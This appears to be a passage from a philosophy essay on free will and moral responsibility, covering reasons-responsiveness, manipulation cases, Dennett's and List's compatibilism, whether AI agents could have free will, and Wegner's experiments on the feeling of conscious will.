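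Even if Eric responded to more reasons, his pattern of responses might still make no sense. Michael McKenna imagines that Edwina would have refused to help Edward only if he had been wearing a Yankees hat, singing a Beatles song or smelling of garlic. She would respond to three things instead of one, but the pattern would be just as perverse. Fischer and Ravizza therefore suggest imagining a sane interviewer who knows the agent's values and beliefs and asks whether the pattern makes sense. This test allows for unusual tastes but requires the agent to be in touch with reality.

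The definition requires much more receptivity than reactivity because people often see what they ought to do and don't do it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Matilda, who is happily waltzing. She would stop for $1,000, but when she hears that her mother is badly hurt, she admits that she should go and keeps dancing. We want to be able to blame Matilda, and Fischer and Ravizza can because they hold that reactivity is "all of a piece": if a mechanism can react to one reason to do otherwise, it can react to all of them.

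### Making the mechanism one's own

If a surgeon installed a reasons-responsive mechanism in a woman overnight, her first actions the next morning would hardly seem to be her own. Fischer and Ravizza therefore also require the agent to have taken responsibility for the mechanism. People normally do this while growing up, as they learn that their choices affect the world and come to accept that others may fairly resent or thank them for those choices. They must also acquire these beliefs in an appropriate way, which rules out brainwashing. Fischer writes in *The Free Will Revolution* that a person who acquires these beliefs makes certain mechanisms "his own".

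This makes responsibility depend partly on how people see themselves, which has odd results. Fischer and Ravizza (2000), in *Replies*, discuss Mele's example of Phil, who has thought hard about determinism and concluded that moral responsibility is a useful myth. If Phil no longer believes that anyone may fairly resent him, he seems to have lost his responsibility through philosophical reflection. Callousness raises the same problem, since we often blame people precisely because they refuse to see themselves as the source of the harm they did.

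### How much one reaction proves

Fischer and Ravizza never say exactly what a mechanism is, or when two situations involve the same one. This matters in their example of Brown, who is addicted to a very pleasant drug called Plezu. He would turn it down only for an exceptionally strong reason, which would give him much more energy or focus than usual. They conclude that a different mechanism would then be operating, so his refusal would be no evidence about the mechanism that leads him to take the drug now. McKenna sees no basis for this, since we could just as well say that Brown has one mechanism, which reacts only to strong reasons. In that case, the fact that a mechanism can react to one reason would not show that it can react to others.

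The drinker who would stop at gunpoint raises the same question of whether the gun reveals an ability he already had or gives him a new one. To decide, Ishtiyaque Haji identifies the mechanism by the desire the person acts on, the motives that give that desire its strength, and the values by which the person judges what to do. With those held fixed, a severe addict reacts to little except the fear of immediate death, which Haji concludes is not enough for free action. Fischer and Ravizza could adopt his proposal, but they would have to give up the idea that one reaction is enough.

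McKenna also objects that the evidence for reactivity always involves a different reason from the one the agent ignored. Matilda is to blame for ignoring her mother's injury, but our evidence that she could have reacted to it is that she would have stopped for $1,000. If determinism is true, she would ignore the injury every time the same past led up to it. Fischer grants that in a deterministic world an agent could not have acted on the reason she ignored, but he replies that her choice still came from a mechanism with a general capacity to respond to that reason. Similarly, a good swimmer who stays on the bank still has the ability to swim. But we know the swimmer has this ability because she has swum in similar conditions, and $1,000 is not much like the injury as a reason to stop.

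McKenna's remedy is to require reactions in more than one situation, though in fewer than receptivity requires. He credits Mele with pointing out that it would be hard to specify how many fewer.

Coates and Swenson treat control as a matter of degree. In their example, Marcia promised to meet a friend at the airport but stayed on the couch because she was depressed. Thomas broke the same kind of promise to watch a film he had already seen many times. Both would have left home for a million dollars, or if the building had been on fire, so both pass the test for reactivity. But we would blame Marcia less. Coates and Swenson propose that an agent is more reactive the less her situation would have had to change for her to act on a sufficient reason. A reproachful phone call might have moved Thomas, while Marcia might have needed the fire. The proposal also helps distinguish people who would have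 left the loading bay to avoid a fine of 50 from those who would have left only to save their lives, which the simple incentive account could not do.

Todd and Tognazzini find a gap in Fischer and Ravizza's account of receptivity. In their example, Tony slaps you to amuse his friends. He can see that anyone else's pain is a reason not to slap them but, inexplicably, cannot see that yours is. He recognises plenty of reasons and can act on them, so he seems to have guidance control. Yet it seems unfair to blame him for ignoring a reason he could not recognise. Fischer and Ravizza might say that the pattern of reasons Tony recognises makes no sense, and that his mechanism therefore fails the test. But then he would not be responsible for slapping someone else, such as Jessica, either, even though he knows that her pain is a reason not to.

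Perhaps nobody could be like Tony, because anyone who can see that one person's pain is a reason can see that another's is. But the same problem arises if we imagine a man who recognises every kind of reason except pain. Todd and Tognazzini suggest adding the condition that the agent must be able to recognise the reason that actually counted against the act. Susan Wolf reached a similar condition by a different argument in *Freedom within Reason* (1990). She holds that blame requires the ability to act for the right reasons, but that someone too good to have acted badly still deserves praise.

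### Agents instead of mechanisms

Some philosophers accept Frankfurt's case but would prefer not to appeal to mechanisms. McKenna has argued that we should attribute responsiveness to the person, as most people would. One way to reconcile this with Garcia's presence is to compare responsiveness with fragility. A glass packed in foam will not break if someone drops it, but it is still fragile. Similarly, Garcia would prevent Zappa from acting on Hendrix's request without making Zappa less sensitive to requests.

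Carolina Sartorio's *Causation and Free Will* (2016) considers only the actual causes of an action, but includes absences among them. On her view, Zappa plays the banjo partly because Hendrix has not asked him to stop, and his sensitivity to reasons consists partly in his playing having causes like this. Her account needs neither a mechanism nor an imagined case in which Hendrix visits, but it does require that absences can be causes.

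She also avoids a puzzle that *Reasons-responsiveness and the challenge of irrelevance* raises for Fischer and Ravizza. They say that responsibility depends on how an action actually came about, but they test for it by asking what would have happened in other situations. The article answers with David Lewis's idea that we explain an event by giving information about its causal history. If we learn that a lighter stone would not have broken a window, we learn something about how the window actually broke. Facts about how a mechanism would have responded may similarly tell us something about how an action came about.

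### Professor Plum and the neuroscientists

Any theory of this kind lists conditions for control, and an incompatibilist can imagine a manipulator who causes someone to satisfy them.

1. If manipulators cause a man to kill in a certain way, he is not free or responsible, even though he meets the compatibilist's conditions.
2. A man whom ordinary deterministic causes lead to kill does not differ from him in any relevant respect.
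3. So that man is not free or responsible either.

Derk Pereboom's version has four cases, in all of which Professor Plum murders Ms White for selfish reasons. In Case 1, neuroscientists press a button just before Plum starts to reason, making him reason so selfishly that he decides to kill her. Demetriou explains in *The Soft-line Solution to Pereboom's Four-Case Argument* that Case 1 is meant to show that someone can meet the best-known compatibilist conditions and still lack the control that responsibility requires.

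In Case 2, the neuroscientists program Plum at the start of his life, and he reaches the same decision years later. In Case 3, his community trains him from childhood to reason selfishly, but nobody tampers with his brain. In Case 4, he grows up normally in a deterministic world. Pereboom sees no relevant difference between any case and the next. He thinks the best explanation of why Plum is not responsible in the first three cases is that causes beyond Plum's control determined what he did, which is also true in Case 4.

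Compatibilists who take the "hard line" reject the first premise. Frankfurt held that if a manipulator gave someone a whole new character, that person would be responsible for acting on it. We all owe our characters to circumstances we did not control, and he thought it did not matter whether nature or another person had arranged them. This position is consistent, but many people find it hard to accept in Case 1.

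The soft line is to reject the second premise by finding a relevant difference. Ownership looks promising, because the neuroscientists in Case 1 interfere with a process that Plum never took responsibility for in that form. But in Case 2 they could also program the upbringing in which he comes to see himself as a fair target of resentment, and he would then meet the ownership condition too. A compatibilist who relies on a person's history may therefore have to take the hard line about Case 2.

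Fischer has tried both replies. In 2006 he held that Plum is morally responsible in all four cases, but that this makes him only a candidate for blame. Whether he deserves blame also depends on how he got his values and how hard it was to resist his desires. Fischer gives the example of a woman who kills her husband after years of brutal abuse. He thinks it plausible that she acts wrongly and is responsible but not blameworthy. Pereboom thinks this misses the point, because he means the kind of responsibility that makes someone deserve blame for knowingly doing wrong. In *Responses to John Martin Fischer and Dana Nelkin*, Pereboom describes a later reply in which Fischer appeals to ownership to deny that Plum is responsible in Case 1, but maintains that responsibility is possible in Case 2.

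### What manipulation does to ordinary judgements

Because people's reactions to Plum matter so much here, it helps to know what they are reacting to. Murray and Lombrozo (2017), in *Effects of Manipulation on Attributions of Causation, Free Will, and Moral Responsibility*, ran seven experiments with 480 people each. Each person read one story, in which one agent or thing causes another to do something that kills a third party.

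In one story, a tourist who wants to kill Cedric drops a pill from a Manhattan skyscraper into a cup of coffee. A businessman drinks it, and the drug makes him desperately want to kill someone. He knocks a table into Cedric, who dies. In another version, a pigeon accidentally drops a nut into the coffee. The businessman would rather kill someone than be scalded, so he jumps up and knocks over the table to kill Cedric. There were six such stories, and in other versions a non-human, such as a startled dog, took the businessman's place.

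Participants rated free will, moral responsibility, blame and causation from 1 to 7. The first experiment compared full manipulation with a non-human cause, and the others added one feature of manipulation at a time. The table gives the mean free will ratings for the second person in the versions where he behaves most like a full agent.

| Experiment | What the first agent adds | Without it | With it |
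|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Everything below | 5.62 | 2.64 |
| 2 | Being human | 2.48 | 2.24 |
| 3 | Acting intentionally | 4.18 | 3.81 |
| 4 | Foreseeing the second person's action | 4.07 | 4.29 |
| 5 | Intending that action | 5.81 | 5.34 |
| 6 | Intending the death | 5.43 | 4.72 |
| 7 | Bypassing the second person's normal reasoning | 5.23 | 2.78 |

(Ratings are lower in experiments 2 to 4 partly because the second person never intends the death in them.)

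Murray and Lombrozo averaged the four kinds of rating for their statistical tests. Being human, acting intentionally and foreseeing the action did not significantly affect how people judged the second person. The two intentions lowered his ratings a little, and bypassing lowered them a lot.

The researchers also checked whether people were just dividing a fixed amount of blame between two culprits. In several experiments, the first agent's ratings fell when the second was more of an agent, although the second (the businessman) could not have influenced the first (the tourist). So some of the apparent effect of manipulation probably comes from people dividing blame. The first agent affected the second's ratings significantly more than the reverse only in experiments 1 and 7, which involved bypassing.

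Murray and Lombrozo conclude that the two premises of the manipulation argument cannot both be true if we go by ordinary judgements. In the stories where the second person intends the death, his average responsibility rating fell below the midpoint only when the manipulator bypassed his reasoning. Determinism does not bypass anyone's reasoning, because in a deterministic world people's beliefs, desires and deliberation still help to produce what they do.

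This counts against Case 1, but its implications for the rest of Pereboom's argument are less clear. "Bypassing" usually means that an agent's beliefs, desires and deliberation make no difference to what he does. The drugged businessman's desire to kill does make a difference, and the drug bypasses only the normal process of forming it. A lifelong program or a strict upbringing may work through a person's reasoning, so we cannot infer from these experiments how people would judge Plum in Cases 2 and 3. And someone who calls the businessman free after the pigeon's accident may be assuming that he could have put up with the hot coffee. An incompatibilist would say that he could not have if determinism were true.

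The results do fit a theory of control. It is natural to suppose that a man whom a drug has made desperate to kill would not respond to reasons, while a man who kills to avoid being scalded has weighed one thing against another, even if badly.

### Whether responding to reasons takes consciousness

Fischer and Ravizza define receptivity and reactivity without mentioning experience. Gideon Yaffe, in a passage Shepherd quotes, draws the natural conclusion that "there is no reason to suppose that consciousness is required for reasons-responsiveness". Shepherd notes that others assume a connection, Markus Schlosser explicitly. Most leading defenders of the theory rarely mention the subject.

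The disagreement depends partly on which kind of consciousness they mean. To recognise that a price is too high and act on it in an understandable range of cases, an agent must be able to use information flexibly, which is close to access consciousness. Reflective consciousness seems unnecessary at the moment of action, as it was for the driver who braked for a child. It is less clear whether phenomenal consciousness is necessary. Perhaps humans can take in unfamiliar reasons only when they experience something. Schlosser's assumption would then be right about us, but it would not follow that every possible agent must be built the same way.

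A stronger argument for requiring experience is that an agent may need it to understand some reasons. Tony cannot see your pain as a reason, and a being that had never felt anything might be unable to see anyone's as one. It could learn that people avoid pain and complain about it without understanding what is bad about it. But Fischer and Ravizza test understanding by the pattern of reasons an agent would recognise. An unfeeling agent could pass that test if it reliably treated more pain as a stronger reason, animals' pain as a reason too, and the pain of a necessary injection as worth causing.

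Fischer contrasts Plum with "a mere robot" because he thinks a robot lacks the relevant control, and he doesn't mention feeling. The machine in the café might well lack that control, since all we know is that it responds to incentives. But suppose that it would also have left the wallet if it had learned that the owner needed the money for medicine, that it could explain why, and that it had come to accept people's complaints about its conduct as fair. If it still took the wallet, we would have no ground under Fischer and Ravizza's conditions for calling it less responsible than a human thief who took it with a pang of guilt.

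## Free will as flexible choice, with or without consciousness

Daniel Dennett (1942–2024), an American philosopher, asked why anyone would want free will. His book *Elbow Room* (1984) is subtitled "The Varieties of Free Will Worth Wanting". We want to foresee trouble in time to avoid it, to change our plans when we learn something new, and to keep other people from controlling our lives. Dennett thought that a creature could do all this in a deterministic world, and that nobody has any use for a power to break the laws of nature.

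Dennett also denied that free agents need a special ingredient. In a passage that List quotes, he describes a human being as roughly a hundred trillion cells, each a mindless little robot. So if the machine in the café lacks free will, it can't be because its parts blindly follow rules, since ours do too.

### Avoidance and foresight

In *Freedom Evolves* (2003), Dennett argued against the common assumption that determinism makes everything inevitable. He used the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on or off at each step according to how many of their neighbours are on. The rule leaves nothing to chance, yet some patterns move across the grid, and others can destroy a moving pattern that hits them and then repair themselves. Dennett thought that a large enough grid could contain patterns that detect danger and avoid it. "Inevitable" means unavoidable, so if some things in a deterministic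 world avoid harm, not everything in that world is inevitable.

An incompatibilist will answer that the pattern was always going to get out of the way, so the harm was never going to happen. Dennett could grant this. If a woman sees a brick falling and ducks, we say that she avoided it without first asking whether she was always going to duck.

On Dennett's account, evolution has produced creatures increasingly able to avoid harm. A clam closes when something touches it, and a dog learns to keep away from a man who has kicked it. A person can imagine falling off a ladder she has never climbed and ask a friend to hold it. This account explains how foresight can exist in a deterministic world, but not whether anyone in that world deserves blame. Peter van Inwagen, a leading incompatibilist, complained in a review of Dennett's *Elbow Room* that the book did not address whether we can be accountable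 for acts that follow logically from the laws of nature and the remote past.

### Replaying the tape

Sam Harris, a writer trained in neuroscience, argued in *Free Will* (2012) that a murderer was free not to kill only if he could have held back with the universe, including his brain, in exactly the same state. Dennett (2017), in *Reflections on Sam Harris’ “Free Will”*, replies that nobody tests an ability that way. If he is driving at 60 miles an hour and someone asks whether the car can do 80, the answer is yes, although he would have to press harder on the accelerator. Replaying the moment with everything the same wouldn't show this, because the car would do 60 every time.

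Dennett applies this to a bridge player who thoughtlessly plays her ace when the six would have been better. If the moment were replayed, she would play the ace again. He compares her with a doll that always plays its highest card. The doll was not free to play the six, because it would have played the ace in any circumstances, whereas she could have played the six if it had occurred to her. He concludes that freedom involves the ability to have one's choices influenced by relevant changes in the circumstances. This is close to Fischer and Ravizza's idea of responsiveness, but Dennett attributes the ability to the whole person. In his view, infants don't yet have it, and people achieve it much as they learn to read, with a lot of help from others.

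Harris also wrote that a compatibilist would call a puppet free as long as it loved its strings. Dennett answers that the past is not a puppeteer, because it has no intentions toward us. In *Autonomy, Consciousness, and Freedom* (2019), he distinguishes control from causation. A ball in flight and a remote-controlled model plane both obey the laws of physics, but only the plane has someone correcting its course. Other people can try to control us, so he thinks we need to keep some of our thinking private.

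This lets Dennett distinguish the neuroscientists who manipulate Professor Plum from an ordinary upbringing. But in Murray and Lombrozo's experiments, a manipulator's intentions only slightly affected people's judgements.

Dennett doesn't think an act has to be conscious to be free. A woman who says "thank you" out of habit is unaware of what in her brain made her say it, but he counts it as a free action because she would have overridden the habit if she'd had a reason to. In *Elbow Room* he imagined non-conscious creatures that could evaluate themselves rationally and respond appropriately to reasons we gave them. Nahmias and colleagues quote his question about them: "Isn't that what freedom hinges upon, whether or not it amounts to consciousness?"

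The end of that question matters because Dennett doubted that consciousness is anything beyond abilities like these. A talk abstract in CMU Humanists' *Carl Sagan Fest, featuring Daniel Dennett* (2018) goes further, proposing that human consciousness is itself a product of all the degrees of freedom that society calls on us to control. If so, it is a mistake to imagine a machine with all our powers of self-control but no experience.

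### Three conditions

Christian List, a philosopher in Munich, builds on Dennett but asks for more. On his account, an entity has free will if and only if it meets three conditions:

- Intentional agency: it pursues goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires.
- Alternative possibilities: more than one course of action is open to it.
- Causal control: its beliefs, desires and intentions make the difference to what it does.

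A belief here is any state that represents how things are, and a desire is any state that represents a goal or ranks possible outcomes.

List spells out causal control with two counterfactuals, which are statements about what would happen if things were different. Take a committee member who raises her arm because she intends to vote yes. Her intention is a difference-making cause if both of these are true:

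1. If she did not have the intention, she would not raise her arm.
2. If she had the intention in other similar circumstances, she would raise her arm then too.

The first counterfactual is false if we replace her intention with the exact state of all her neurons. If one neuron had fired slightly later, she would almost certainly still have intended to vote yes and still have raised her arm. Her intention made the difference, even though some neural state had to implement it.

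List disagrees with some of Dennett's work about alternative possibilities. Martin Luther supposedly told his accusers, "Here I stand; I can do no other". Dennett accepted that Luther could not have done otherwise and still called the choice free. List thinks that Luther could have recanted but was not prepared to betray his values by doing so.

List (2012), in *Free will, determinism, and the possibility of doing otherwise*, also rejects the usual compatibilist ways of weakening "could". As we have seen, "she would have if she had tried" is true even of someone who is psychologically incapable of trying. A general ability isn't enough either, because a pianist who plays a Beethoven sonata flawlessly at home may freeze at an audition and be unable to play it there. List concludes that doing otherwise has to be possible outright. *No easy compatibilism* explains that compatibilists who defend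 the ability to do otherwise usually deny either that the past is fixed or that the laws are, which many philosophers are unwilling to do. List hopes to defend this ability while accepting that both are fixed.

### Four micro-states and two macro-states

His solution is to distinguish two levels of description. A micro-state is a complete physical description of the world at a moment. A macro-state describes only the agent's psychology and the surroundings relevant to it, so many micro-states can correspond to the same macro-state.

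A man stands over the lost wallet in a very small world. This world has four possible micro-states, and its law gives each of them exactly one successor.

| Micro-state now | Macro-state now | Next micro-state | Next macro-state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Looking at the wallet | 1 | Looking at the wallet |
| 2 | Looking at the wallet | 3 | Holding the wallet |
| 3 | Holding the wallet | 4 | Holding the wallet |
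| 4 | Holding the wallet | 3 | Holding the wallet |

Each micro-state has only one possible successor, but "looking at the wallet" has two, because the man takes the wallet if the micro-state is 2 and leaves it if the micro-state is 1.

List puts this more formally. A history h assigns a state to every moment, and h_t is the part of it up to time t. Determinism says that for any two possible histories h and h′ and any time t,

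if h_t = h′_t, then h = h′.

If determinism is true, histories that have been the same so far stay the same for ever. The two micro-histories that begin with the man looking are 1, 1, 1, … and 2, 3, 4, 3, …. They differ from the start, so they are consistent with determinism. Translated into macro-states, they become looking, looking, looking, … and looking, holding, holding, holding, …. These agree at the first moment and then diverge, so determinism is false at the macro-level. List says that the man can take the wallet, in the sense relevant to free will, if he takes it in some possible macro-history that matches the actual one so far.

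Grouping micro-states doesn't guarantee this result. If micro-state 1 had also led to 3, looking would always have led to holding, and both levels would have been deterministic. So whether people have open options is partly a question for psychology. List accepts that a deterministic psychology would rule out free will as he understands it. He thinks we are unlikely to get one, because upbringing, genes and the like explain only part of the variation in what people do. That is weak evidence, since the rest of the variation might come from beliefs and moods that nobody measured.

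### Whether the openness is only ignorance

Suppose the man is in fact in micro-state 1. The physical facts already settle that he will never take the wallet. Saying that he could take it looks like saying that a covered coin could be tails, when it has already landed heads and we just haven't looked.

List replies that agential possibility doesn't depend on what anybody knows. Even someone who knew the micro-state could truthfully say that the man's psychological state and situation were compatible with taking the wallet. When a judge asks whether Brutus could have chosen not to murder Caesar, he means in view of Brutus's capacities as an agent, not in view of the position of every particle. List borrows this point from the linguist Angelika Kratzer, who holds that "can" always means "can, in view of" something the context supplies.

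List also takes the psychological level seriously because we usually decide what exists by looking at our best scientific theories, and our best theories of human behaviour describe people as choosing from a set of options. An option can matter even if nobody takes it, as when a union wins a pay rise because it could strike. List argues that the absence of options from physics is no reason to dismiss them, since beliefs and desires are also absent and few people conclude that they are unreal.

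I think this answers the charge of ignorance but not every worry behind it.

 

Gebharter (2019) uses a probabilistic model in *Free will as a higher-level phenomenon* to argue that, given List's own assumptions, physical determinism makes doing otherwise impossible at the agential level too. *Compatibilist libertarianism* describes a case where physical detail affects what an agent can do. A simple, similar example is a runner with a weak blood vessel that will burst as soon as she sets off. No psychological theory mentions the vessel, but it would be odd to say that she can finish the race.

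List could handle the runner by adding a condition he considers in a footnote, that the agent would succeed if she tried. But suppose a hidden detail in her brain will keep her from trying. List has to say that this detail doesn't count, whereas an incompatibilist will say that it matters as much as the blood vessel. *Substantive Agency and Computational Non-Anticipability* (Clech, 2026) requires that "substantive" agency have no earlier causes that settle the act. List's account doesn't offer this to anyone who thinks free acts require it too.

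Another objection is that if the man's psychology is compatible with both taking and leaving the wallet, whichever he does seems to happen by chance. According to List, several actions can be possible even when only one is rational. Luther could have recanted, but only standing firm fitted his convictions, so he did not stand firm by chance.

This works for Luther but less well for someone who is torn. In a story of Dennett's, you must answer three questions to save the world from a space pirate, and a random quantum event decides whether you answer each one with a button or a pedal. You still deserve the credit, because chance affects only how you answer, not whether you say yes or no. But for the man who is equally drawn to taking and leaving the wallet, the micro-state settles whether he takes it, which is what we would blame him for. List admits that libertarians face the same difficulty.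 Dennett largely avoids it, because he never required this kind of openness.

### Thermostats, chess programs and language models

List denies that a thermostat has free will, even though it "believes" that the room is at 17 degrees, "desires" 20, and turns on the heating. It also satisfies both counterfactuals, since it would not have turned on the heating if it had registered 20 degrees, and it turns on the heating in other rooms at 17. On his view, we should attribute free will to a system only if treating it as a choosing agent explains it clearly better than not doing so, and we can explain a simple thermostat perfectly well by a strip of metal that bends as it cools.

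He says the same about a chess program that scores every legal move and plays the best one. Before the program finishes calculating, it has options in the sense that several moves are legal, although its choice is already fixed. We could instead describe it as a function that assigns a next move to each position. The AI researcher David McAllester, quoted by Boylston Chess Club (2005), saw less difference between the program and himself.

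List's verdict on the chess program is harder to accept than his verdict on the thermostat. Nobody could write out the program's function position by position, so in practice we specify it by saying that the program picks the move with the highest score. List concedes in a footnote that this description may not eliminate choice. He also says that he always orders a non-alcoholic drink in restaurants but could order something else. If a predictable diner has options that he never takes, it isn't obvious why bad but legal moves are not options for the program. Since List allows free will to come in degrees, he could say that the program has a very small amount of it, as Tomasik does of Willy.

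More complicated systems are better candidates for free will. Frank Martela, a Finnish philosopher and psychology researcher, argued in 2025 that some agents built on large language models have "functional free will", as Neuroscience News reported in *Does AI Have Free Will?*. His two examples are Voyager, which plays the video game Minecraft, sets itself goals, makes plans and revises them when they fail, and Spitenik, an imaginary assassin drone. Martela holds that we can't understand or predict either without assuming that it has goals, faces alternatives and acts on its intentions. He does not claim that either is conscious.

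List is more cautious about existing systems. He also dislikes the word "functional" because it suggests a lesser kind of free will. A language model may give inconsistent answers to different prompts, which makes it doubtful that it has stable beliefs. But an accurate picture of the world would help it predict text, and List cites work in which Gurnee and Tegmark found individual units in language models that encode places and dates. That is some evidence of belief-like states, though much weaker evidence of desires. List doesn't see it as a problem that many systems act only when prompted, since a hibernating animal is also inactive for long periods and is still an agent when it wakes up.

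Meeting all three conditions would not by itself make a system open to blame. List thinks great apes probably have free will but lack the moral understanding that responsibility requires. The machine in the café could likewise have taken the wallet of its own free will without being responsible for the theft.

### Agency without experience

A philosophical zombie would pursue goals, choose among options and act on its intentions just as we do, so by List's conditions it would have free will without feeling anything. He concludes that consciousness is not necessary for free will. It isn't sufficient either, because we can imagine a being that has experiences but never chooses or controls anything. He accepts that in nature, free agents and conscious beings may largely be the same creatures, but he regards this as a fact about the animals that happened to evolve.

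List's argument depends heavily on his definitions. None of the three conditions mentions experience, so unsurprisingly a being without experience can meet them. List acknowledges this. He prefers "thin" definitions, which build as little as possible into each concept, so that we can study free will and consciousness separately and then find out how they are related. That is a sensible way to organise research, but it gives someone who thinks experience is a fourth condition of free will no reason to change their mind. Dennett would object for a different reason, since he denied that the idea of a zombie makes sense.

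List acknowledges that consciousness would be necessary for free will if intentional agency required it. Some philosophers think it does. John Searle argued that a state can be a genuine belief or desire only if it could in principle become conscious. On his view, the driver who stopped at three red lights without noticing them still had beliefs about the lights, because she could have become conscious of them. The café machine, on the same view, has no beliefs or desires, and we speak loosely when we say it wanted the wallet, as we do when we say a plant wants water.

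A defender of List can question whether the missing experience would explain anything. Something in the machine represented the wallet as valuable and unguarded, and the machine would have acted differently if that representation had been different. If Searle won't call this a belief, we need another word for it, but it still explains the theft as a belief would. This is a good reply if free will is mainly a concept for explaining behaviour, but a weaker one if we want to know whether anything was at stake for the machine when it chose. Nahmias and colleagues think nothing can be at stake for an agent without feelings.

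The demand for consciousness can also be more or less strict. Semler (2025) describes a strict version, in which moral agents must be aware of what they are doing and consciously control it. Maureen Sie denies that every act must meet this requirement, but still holds that moral agency requires consciousness. On her view, a person who says "thank you" out of habit, as in Dennett's example, can still be a moral agent, but a zombie, which lacks consciousness, cannot.

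List distinguishes free will from the experience of free will, which is the sense of choosing for oneself. A person could have that experience even if free will were an illusion, and if an unconscious machine can have free will, it can do so without that experience.

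## Wegner's experiments on the feeling of willing an action

When a woman reaches for a cup, she feels that she is moving her arm, not just that it is moving. The feeling of conscious will is this experience of deliberately causing one's own action. In *Apparent Mental Causation* (1999), Wegner and Wheatley compare it to sensations such as seeing red and ask what produces it.

People also speak of the will as a cause, for instance when they say that a man gave up smoking by sheer force of will. Wegner distinguished this from the feeling of willing an action. We can find out whether the man felt he willed something by asking him. But we can find out whether his conscious intention caused it only by checking whether actions of that sort regularly follow intentions of that sort, and whether anything else could explain the sequence. His feeling may or may not be a good guide to the cause.

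### Doing something and feeling that one does it

Wegner sorted cases by whether a person is doing something and whether she feels that she is.

| | Feels that she is doing it | Does not feel that she is doing it |
|---|---|---|
| Doing it | Normal action: she reaches for a cup | Automatism: she pushes a table at a séance and thinks a spirit is moving it |
| Not doing it | Illusion of control: she presses a dead lift button and feels that she has called the lift | Normal inaction: she watches someone else reach for a cup |

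Séances were fashionable in the nineteenth century. People sat round a table with their hands on it, waiting for a spirit to move it, and sometimes it turned so fast that they could hardly keep up. In 1853 the physicist Michael Faraday put devices that measured force between the sitters' hands and the table, and found that their hands were pushing it. Similarly, people using a Ouija board rest their fingers together on a pointer and feel that it moves by itself from letter to letter, spelling out a message.

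A hypnotized man who is told that his arm is getting heavier may report that it sank without his moving it, even though he knew which movement was coming. People with alien hand syndrome, which usually follows brain damage, typically don't know what the hand will do next. One patient was playing draughts when his left hand made a move he didn't want. He took it back with his right hand, and the left hand made it again.

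In facilitated communication, a helper steadies the hand of someone with a communication disorder while that person types. Tests showed that the words came from the helpers, many of whom sincerely believed they were passing on the other person's words. Wegner and Fuller reproduced the effect with students. Each student sat with a partner's fingers resting on top of their own, over a "yes" key and a "no" key, and tried to sense the partner's unconscious movements and press the keys on the partner's behalf. The student heard easy questions, such as whether Washington, DC is the capital of the United States, and thought the partner heard them too. The partner was working for the researchers and heard nothing. The students gave the right answer 87% of the time, yet credited the partner with 37% of the influence on the answers.

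Wegner and Wheatley count behaviour as voluntary if people can start or stop it in response to instructions or rewards, however it feels to them. This is close to incentive-responsiveness, and by this test the helpers and table-turners were probably performing real actions, since they could have taken their hands away for a small reward. The alien hand is more doubtful, because the draughts player was already trying to stop it and couldn't. He seems to have lacked control as well as the feeling of it, like Jim in Shepherd's experiment. The helpers are therefore a better example of control without the feeling of will. They are still not much like the machine in the café, because they are conscious throughout and lack only that feeling.

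### Priority, consistency and exclusivity

According to Wegner's theory of apparent mental causation, people feel they have willed an action when they interpret one of their own thoughts as its cause. Suppose that on a windless day you look at a branch, think that it is about to move, and see it move. If the same thing happened again a little later, you would start to feel that you were somehow moving the branch.

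You would not feel this if the branch had moved before you thought of it, if you had thought of the branch and a nearby chicken had moved instead, or if you had seen a lumberjack shaking the tree. The theory accordingly has three principles:

- Priority: the thought comes shortly before the action.
- Consistency: the thought fits the action.
- Exclusivity: the action has no other apparent cause.

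It is unclear how shortly before the act the thought must occur. Wegner and Wheatley estimate the limit at between 3 seconds, about the time an ambiguous drawing takes to flip from one appearance to the other, and 30 seconds, about as long as people can hold something in mind without rehearsing it. A woman who imagines tipping soup over her boss's head, forgets about it, and does it days later at a dinner party would not feel that she had willed it. On Wegner's theory, months of planning add little to the feeling of will unless the plan comes back to mind just before the act, even though courts treat premeditated crimes as clear cases of free will.

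Consistency may explain dowsing, in which people search for water with a forked stick. Small movements of the dowser's wrists make the stick swing in ways that are hard to predict. He cannot match its movement to anything he intended, so he feels that the stick moves by itself. Consistency may also help explain why some people with schizophrenia hear voices. If the thought "Eat the wax fruit" occurs to someone during a conversation about the weather, it fits nothing she was about to think, and she may hear it as somebody else's.

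Exclusivity fits facilitated communication, since the partner is another possible cause of the typing. It fits hypnosis less easily. The hypnotist is another possible cause of the sinking arm, but people follow instructions all day without losing the feeling that they are acting. Wegner and Wheatley suggest that a hypnotist gives so many easy instructions, such as "close your eyes", that the person gradually comes to treat the hypnotist as the cause and his own thoughts as echoes. This is plausible, but they fitted the explanation to hypnosis afterwards.

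They also draw a diagram of how the feeling arises:

1. An unconscious process produces the thought of the action.
2. Another unconscious process produces the action.
3. These two processes may or may not influence each other.
4. The person notices the thought and then the action, and infers that the thought caused the action. The feeling of will comes from this inference.

A barometer falls before a storm, but low air pressure causes both, and someone who knew nothing about air pressure might think that barometers bring storms. In Wegner's diagram, the arrow from thought to action is likewise only apparent, and he went on to conclude that conscious will is an illusion. But his account of the feeling of willing could hold even if thoughts do cause actions, because people can infer a cause and be right. The experiments test when people infer that their thoughts caused their actions.

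### The I Spy study

If the feeling of will is an inference, it should be possible to make people feel that they did something they didn't do. Wegner and Wheatley tried this with 51 undergraduates at the University of Virginia. Each sat across a table from a partner who was secretly working for the researchers. Both put their fingertips on a small board mounted on a computer mouse and together moved a cursor in slow circles over a picture of about 50 toys from the children's book *I Spy*.

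About every 30 seconds, the student heard ten seconds of music through headphones, which was the signal to stop the cursor. After each stop, the student made a mark on a line from "I allowed the stop to happen" to "I intended to make the stop", and the researchers converted the mark to a score from 0 to 100. The student also heard a word on each trial, such as "swan", and believed the partner was hearing different words.

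On most trials the partner let the student choose where to stop. But on four trials the partner followed instructions given through the headphones and forced the cursor to stop on a particular toy. The student heard the name of that toy 30 seconds, 5 seconds or 1 second before the stop, or 1 second after it.

The average rating for forced stops was 52. Ratings were higher when the word came 5 seconds or 1 second before the stop, and lower when it came 30 seconds before or 1 second after, as the priority principle predicts. The researchers plotted these four averages but didn't print the numbers. Stops that students made themselves had an average rating of 56, in the same range as forced stops with a well-timed word.

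The researchers also checked whether hearing a toy's name made the students steer towards it, which would mean they had some part in the forced stops. On trials where the students were free to stop anywhere, they stopped on average 7.60 cm from a toy when they had just heard its name and 7.83 cm from it when the word was for something not in the picture. The difference was not significant.

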